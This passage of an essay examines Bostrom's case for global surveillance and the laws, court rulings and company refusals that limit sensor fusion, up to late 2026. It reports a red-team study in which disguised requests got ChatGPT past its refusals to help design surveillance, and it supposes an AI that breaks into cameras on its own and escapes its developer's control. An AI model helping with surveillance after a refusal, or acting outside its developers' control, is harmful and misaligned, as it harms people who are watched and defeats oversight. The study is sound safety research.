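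### Whether less would be enough

Bostrom's practical advice is much more modest than the Panopticon. He suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and better protection for whistleblowers. Companies could make DNA to order under close supervision instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anybody. He also wants more work on outbreak monitoring and air filters. These measures could stop a weapon that needs rare equipment, but not one made from common items such as glass, metal and a battery.

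Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* says that a panopticon is neither necessary nor sufficient, because good vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat an engineered virus. In the discussion below it, a commenter replied that Bostrom is discussing a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so those defences are assumed to have failed. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. He is right that a definition cannot show that any such technology exists. But another commenter weakened his alternative by pointing out that an attacker may need to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere.

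The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see data showing that individuals are becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. The missing data do not refute Bostrom, because a sudden discovery like the one in the Szilard example would not show up in a trend beforehand. But without such data, Bostrom has no way to say whether the probability is 1% or 50%, and the strength of his argument depends on that number.

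In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, so that dangerous ones can be found in advance and avoided. He compares this to a mechanic knowing which parts of a car tend to fail instead of monitoring all of them. A map would help funders decide what not to support. However, a map detailed enough to be reliable would also help attackers, and its makers would face Szilard's problem of how to warn people without telling them too much.

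### How few mistakes the system could make

Bostrom predicts that after losing a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that means 830,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000 worldwide. To stay within that limit for a year, a system that judged everyone afresh each day could wrongly condemn only about one person in 3.65 million per day.

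Missed attackers matter more, because even if the system caught 99.9% of 8,300 bombers, about eight cities would be destroyed. If a single release of a virus could kill billions, the system would have to stop all 8,300 attackers, and the chance of that would be 0.999⁸³⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. Presumably far fewer people would want to kill billions than to destroy a city, and with 100 such people, the chance of stopping them all rises to 90%. The system's value therefore depends heavily on how many such people there are, which nobody has measured.

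Ćirković thinks that surveillance could make this group larger, because oppression drives some people to hate humanity. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and by Bostrom's own arithmetic, doubling the group would raise the risk by only 5% or 10%. Ćirković's concern is more serious for a system that already misses a few people, because it would miss more as the group grew.

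### Who would be in charge, and who would be exempt

Bostrom describes several dangers himself. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system that stayed switched off until an emergency would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could turn it on.

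Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a government from rushing into a worse one during a crisis. This is possible, but he concedes in a footnote that a well-run system might also inspire imitations without its safeguards. An existing system can also be put to new uses, as happened in Ecuador, where the intelligence agency later used a camera network built for the emergency services.

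Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to decide what protects "humanity". They fear that emergency powers would go to a global security elite that served its own interests in everyone's name. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, which would exclude most political repression. But he writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else. People outside that superpower would have little say in what it suppressed. Tabarrok adds that a government able to see everything might still fail to stop a pandemic, or might even start one in order to stay in power.

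Secret exemptions would be hard to prevent because some would be justified. The killing of Khamenei showed how useful recordings of a leader's bodyguards are to an enemy, so presidents, spies and soldiers could reasonably ask not to wear the tag. These exemptions would cover many of the people best able to build weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom says who would watch the freedom officers, but not whether heads of state would wear a tag.

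The equivalent for the Nanny would be a hidden command that made it obey its developers. Goertzel replies that developers would be afraid to include one, since rivals who suspected it was there might capture and torture them for the password. But honest developers would face the same danger, because they could not easily prove there was no password. Goertzel's other suggestion, an open and international project, is better because outsiders could inspect the work.

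### Dissent and experiment

Bostrom thinks people who believe everything is recorded might become blander and more guarded. Some evidence supports this. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and most readers had presumably done nothing wrong.

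Perfect enforcement could also make bad laws last longer. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Many men broke the law, formed relationships and found allies, and some of them helped to change public opinion. If the police had stopped every offence in advance, far fewer people would have known someone the law harmed. Bostrom could answer that his case covers only acts like destroying a city, but the tag records everything, and a software change would be enough to extend the list of forbidden acts.

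Bostrom also suggests that if nobody could get away with violence or fraud, strangers might trust one another more and courts could impose milder punishments. Greater trust is plausible in business between strangers, but friends and political allies often need to speak without a record.

### Showing less, or showing it to everyone

Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve before the system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information needed. Cryptography can already do this for some simple searches. In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed a way for police to find phones that had been near several crime scenes without learning the other numbers on the lists. In simplified form, one agency scrambles each number *x* with a secret key *a*, and another scrambles the result with its own key *b*.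 Because

(*xᵃ*)ᵇ = (*xᵇ*)ᵃ,

where both sides are remainders after division by a large prime number, the same phone gives the same scrambled result on every list. The agencies can spot repeats, and they need both keys to reveal a number.

This protects people as long as the agencies do not secretly cooperate. It is also much better suited to matching phone numbers than to the Panopticon's main task, because software normally needs the video itself to judge whether someone's hand movements look suspicious.

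The physicist and novelist David Brin would open the recordings to everyone. In *The Transparent Society* (1998) he argued that cameras would spread no matter what people did, so citizens should be able to look through them too, including those in police stations. In 2008 Schneier objected that equal access does not give people equal power: a citizen and an officer may see each other's records, but only the officer can make an arrest. Brin rejected this, arguing that the powerful will watch anyway and ordinary people are safer if they can watch the powerful too.

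A bystander's video of George Floyd's death in Minneapolis in 2020 supports Brin's argument. It contradicted the first police account and helped to convict an officer of murder. But this worked because newspapers could publish the video and a court could act on it. China's Sharp Eyes programme, by contrast, let residents of Pingyi watch their neighbours through street cameras but did not let them watch officials.

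Making the recordings public would also conflict with Bostrom's purpose, because a video of somebody assembling an easily made bomb would teach others to make one. The authorities would have to keep the most important recordings secret, and outsiders could not check whether arrests based on them were justified.

### If the technology worked perfectly

A perfect system would make no false accusations and miss no attackers, so the objections about errors would disappear. Much of Ćirković's worry would also disappear, because newly radicalised people could not carry out an attack. The objections about power would become stronger, because a perfect system that served a bad government would leave dissidents none of the gaps they can hope for today, such as an overlooked message or a camera pointing the wrong way. Similarly, a perfectly reliable Nanny with a mistaken goal would pursue it for 200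 years.

Whether to build the system would then depend on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a devastating attack that only total surveillance could prevent, and *t* the chance that the system itself leads to lasting tyranny. If *D* and *T* are the harms of the two outcomes, and one ignores all other costs and benefits, the system is worth building only if

*pD* > *tT*.

Bostrom estimates neither probability. Narrower measures, such as supervising DNA synthesis, reduce *p* while adding little to *t*, which is a good reason to try them first. His full remedy also requires global governance, and Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism far more likely if only one country is left. An institution that left countries independent would be less dangerous than a single world state, but it would still need enough power to make every country watch its citizens.

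## Laws and refusals that limit who may join sensors together

Bostrom's remedy would require more surveillance, but most of the relevant laws in force at the end of 2026 limit it. Each of these laws blocks only part of the scenario. A law may bar someone from accessing a device, combining its records with others, or acting on the result.

| Rule or refusal | What it mainly blocks | Whom it binds | Start |
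|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live biometric identification in public | Fusion of live video with a list of faces | Police | February 2025 |
| US court rulings on location records | Access to records of people's movements without a warrant | Government | 2018, 2021 and 2026 |
| British ban on default passwords | Access to devices | Makers, importers and sellers | April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Access to devices | Makers, importers and sellers | Mostly December 2027 |
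| AI companies' refusals | Fusion, and use of the result | Their own customers | Varies by company |

### Europe's ban on live identification

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned police from identifying people live in public places by their faces, voices or other biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The software must identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, do so live or almost live, operate in a place open to the public, and be used for law enforcement. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay. Unlocking a phone with a face is allowed because the phone only checks whether its owner is holding it.

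They may still put up cameras and watch the pictures, but the ban stops them from identifying people in a crowd as it walks past. The same article of the Act forbids anyone to use AI to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A force that wants to use an exception has to go through several steps:

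1. Its national parliament passes a law that allows the exception and names the crimes it covers.
2. The force assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
3. A judge or an independent authority approves each use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start first, but must ask within 24 hours.
4. Two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
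5. The force reports each use to two regulators, one of them the data protection authority.

A police force could, for example, compare a kidnapped girl's photograph with live pictures from a railway station for an afternoon, but it could not leave the software running to look for other people.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban's largest omission is recorded video, so it does not apply if police film a demonstration and search the recording for faces the next day. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, and police may carry them out under certain conditions. Looking for a suspect, for instance, often requires approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours.

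Those conditions will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed that July, postponed them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The delay also covers the article that requires the two-person check on live matches. The digital rights network EDRi had argued in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that police could not lawfully search recordings until the conditions applied and their country had updated its laws. Under that interpretation, the delay prolongs a ban, but a police force may well see it as sixteen more months without the safeguards.

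The cases described earlier relied mostly on searches of stored records. Israel built its files on Khamenei's guards from old images, and an American officer with a Flock login can search up to a month of images. A ban on live biometric identification would not have affected either practice. The ban does not cover searches for cars, even live ones, because number plates are not biometric data.

The Act also exempts systems used only for national security or defence, so a European intelligence service could identify people in real time in its own capital without breaking the Act. The ban also doesn't cover shops and stadiums that look for thieves on their own behalf, though data protection law still applies to them. Dutch and Italian regulators used that law to fine Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of faces from the internet. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable,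 and without offices in Europe it had little reason to pay. EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies may still export systems that the EU bans at home.

Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and that in May governments were still choosing the responsible authorities. Hungary tested the limits of the bans in March 2025, when it outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by their faces, although attending one was a minor offence. Hungarian police send still pictures to a state institute, which compares them with a database, so lawyers could dispute whether this was live identification.

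### When many small observations become a search

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main limit on the government is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge. For a long time it gave people little protection in the street. In 1983 the Supreme Court let police use a hidden radio beeper to follow a car, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went.

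In 2010 an appeals court in Washington reasoned that no passer-by sees all of a person's journeys for a month, and that the whole month reveals far more than the separate trips. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Research on phone data supports it. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Somebody with a few sightings of a person from another source can therefore identify that person's record even if it has no name on it.

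The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of phone-mast records showing 12,898 locations for one suspect. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search and generally required a warrant. It stressed that phone companies keep such records on everybody, so the police can trace the past movements of someone they had never suspected before.

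In 2021 the federal appeals court for the region that includes Baltimore applied the same idea to cameras. The city's police had hired a company in 2020 to fly aircraft that photographed about 90% of the city every second, for up to twelve hours a day, and kept the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as roughly one pixel, so no image could show a face, but an analyst could follow the dot from a shooting to a house, or to a street camera that gave a closer view. The city argued that it could not track anyone from one day to the next because the aircraft did not fly at night. The court disagreed because people usually sleep at home, so an analyst can connect the dot that enters a house in the evening with the one that leaves it in the morning. The city had already ended the programme, but the ruling is still the clearest statement by an American court that sensor fusion can turn harmless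 pictures into a search.

### The Chatrie case

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous locations for phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police chose some of these phones and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside the area. Finally, Google gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

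The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Google's Location History service logged a phone about every two minutes, so two hours come to about 60 locations, compared with roughly 700 in a week of the phone-mast records in Carpenter. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that it was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even one trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, can be private. She also pointed out that the police could pick their two hours from a store of everyone's movements, and called that access a "virtual panopticon". This reasoning gives the data the police could have looked up as much weight as the data they did look up, so it better suits a system that records everything and searches it later.

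The government also relied on an older rule that people lose their privacy in records they hand to a business, such as a bank, but the Court refused to apply it. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on and had told some of them that their phones would not work correctly without it, so the Court doubted that users had, in any ordinary sense, chosen to share their movements.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Chatrie may lose even if it was invalid, because judges often admit evidence when officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that Google, which moved Location History onto users' own phones in 2025, says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. That change probably protects Google's users more than the ruling does.

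It is also unclear how far the three rulings protect people from ordinary street cameras. The Carpenter opinion expressly did not question the use of conventional security cameras, and Kagan distinguished the 1983 beeper case partly because the police had followed that car only on public roads. A judge who follows the Baltimore decision might require a warrant for a month of Flock's plate scans in a city full of its cameras. Another judge could reply that the cameras photograph cars only in public view.

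The usual penalty for an illegal search is that prosecutors cannot use the evidence. This matters to a detective who wants a conviction, but much less to an intelligence service that never intended to go to court.

### Buying the records instead

A government agency can often buy phone location records instead of getting a warrant for them. A weather or shopping app sends an advertising company the phone's location and its advertising number, which identifies the phone but not its owner. Brokers collect these records from many apps and sell them. The buyer can usually work out the owner's name from where the phone is at night.

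Agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to data they buy, because they force nobody to hand it over and a private company could buy it too. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think Carpenter required a warrant for this. According to Just Security, Chatrie does not address the question. The practice weakens all three rulings, because an agency that needs a warrant to get two hours of records from Google may be able to buy months of similar records from a broker.

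In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted government purchases of personal data from brokers, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against individual brokers. Under a settlement announced in December 2024, Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold data to government agencies, agreed to stop selling records of visits to places such as clinics and churches. The settlement makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, which cover many of the disputed sales to government.

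### Passwords and updates

Device-security laws make it harder to break into a camera in the first place. Since 29 April 2024, Britain has barred connected consumer devices from being sold with a password shared by every unit, such as "admin". Each device must have a unique password or one set by its owner. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and tell buyers how long the device will get updates, though it may choose a short period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

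The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. It became law in December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure settings switched on, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Separate EU rules have required basic security in new wireless devices since August 2025.

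Neither law does much to protect devices that people already own. The 24-hour warning covers older products, but their makers don't have to repair them. If owners replace cameras at a steady rate and each camera lasts seven years, a little over a third of those in British homes in December 2026 would have been sold under the password rule. In the EU, half of all cameras would meet the new requirements by the middle of 2031, and the last old ones would be replaced at the end of 2034. Cheap devices may take longer to replace, since people tend to keep a television box until it breaks.

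These rules also deal poorly with some of the weaknesses described earlier. The simulated devices in the television-box study had a debug port with no password, and it is doubtful whether a rule requiring unique passwords covers such a port. The BadBox devices often left the factory already infected, and a good password would not have removed the infection. The Cyber Resilience Act also makes importers responsible, but a regulator first has to find the importer, and a buyer may have ordered the box directly from a seller abroad.

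### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AI companies can refuse to supply the model that would combine the sensors' data. The most public refusal came in February 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department already used Claude, Anthropic's model, on classified networks and wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

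Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once. The department replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. The second point has some merit, since voters can't remove the head of a company. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection against these purchases, because they are legal.

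On 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

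OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the president's order, giving the department a replacement almost at once. This agreement too ruled out mass domestic surveillance, so the department accepted some of the limits it had been fighting over. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, where it has more control over their use. After critics called the wording loose, OpenAI added a clause in March covering commercially bought data.

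Both companies' limits concern surveillance inside the United States. Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the terms would not have ruled out an operation like the one in Tehran.

A company's refusal can also come too late. In 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut the unit off from some services in September, but according to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

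### Whether ChatGPT helps design surveillance

A company's contract binds large customers, but ordinary users deal with the model directly. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance, using 110 requests in seven categories, including camera networks, facial recognition software, profiles of individuals and automatic monitoring of activists. Half the requests were plain, and half were disguised in ways known to get round refusals. Each went to the free public website between March and May 2026, in a new session without an account, and a person read every answer.

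ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of the 110 requests, or 66%. It helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. Of the 22 plain requests that failed, eight succeeded when retried with a disguise. The two sets contained different requests, so the gap between 33 and 40 is weak evidence of how much disguise helps.

The category that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as street cameras with national face databases, had the highest rate, at 11 out of 12. Disinformation and censorship had the lowest, at 8 out of 18. Twelve requests is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a request to connect two databases looks like routine engineering, and a model trained to spot obviously harmful requests may miss a danger that comes only from the combination.

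A few answers began with a refusal and then gave code for a narrower version of the task. Two automatic graders that other researchers use scored these answers as harmless, so a company that measures safety by counting refusals could miss them.

Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to get a range of answers, so 66% is not the rate at which ChatGPT would help a typical user. Some requests were also ordinary, such as one for a system that handles 500 cameras, which a stadium might want. Hussain did not check how much of the same information a web search would find. An experienced engineer would probably gain little from these answers, but a small police force or a jealous husband might gain more.

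OpenAI can also act after its models have been misused. Hussain cites its February 2025 ban on accounts, apparently run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media. OpenAI could cut off access because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, but an account ban wouldn't stop someone who had downloaded an open model.

### An AI that nobody authorised

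Lawmakers wrote these rules for police forces, manufacturers and customers, whom a regulator or court can find and punish. An AI that broke into cameras on its own would do so without a judge's approval or a contract.

Laws against hacking apply more directly, because breaking into a camera is a crime in most countries. When one EU government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malicious software, the European Commission replied that existing law, including a 2013 directive on attacks against computers, seemed to cover the risk. This is reasonable if a criminal launches the program. But such laws generally require that a person intended the break-in, and there may be no such person if the AI acted without being told to. Its developer might only have been careless, and the owners of the hijacked machines are victims.

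A few newer rules address this danger by placing duties on developers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary code that accompanies it lists loss of control as one of them. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. These duties may prevent an escape, but they would do little about a copy already running on other people's computers, because fining the developer would not switch it off.

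Device security is the exception because it works without anyone having to identify the intruder. A unique password keeps out both human intruders and AIs. It would not stop an AI already working inside a camera manufacturer, because the AI could use the company's own login.
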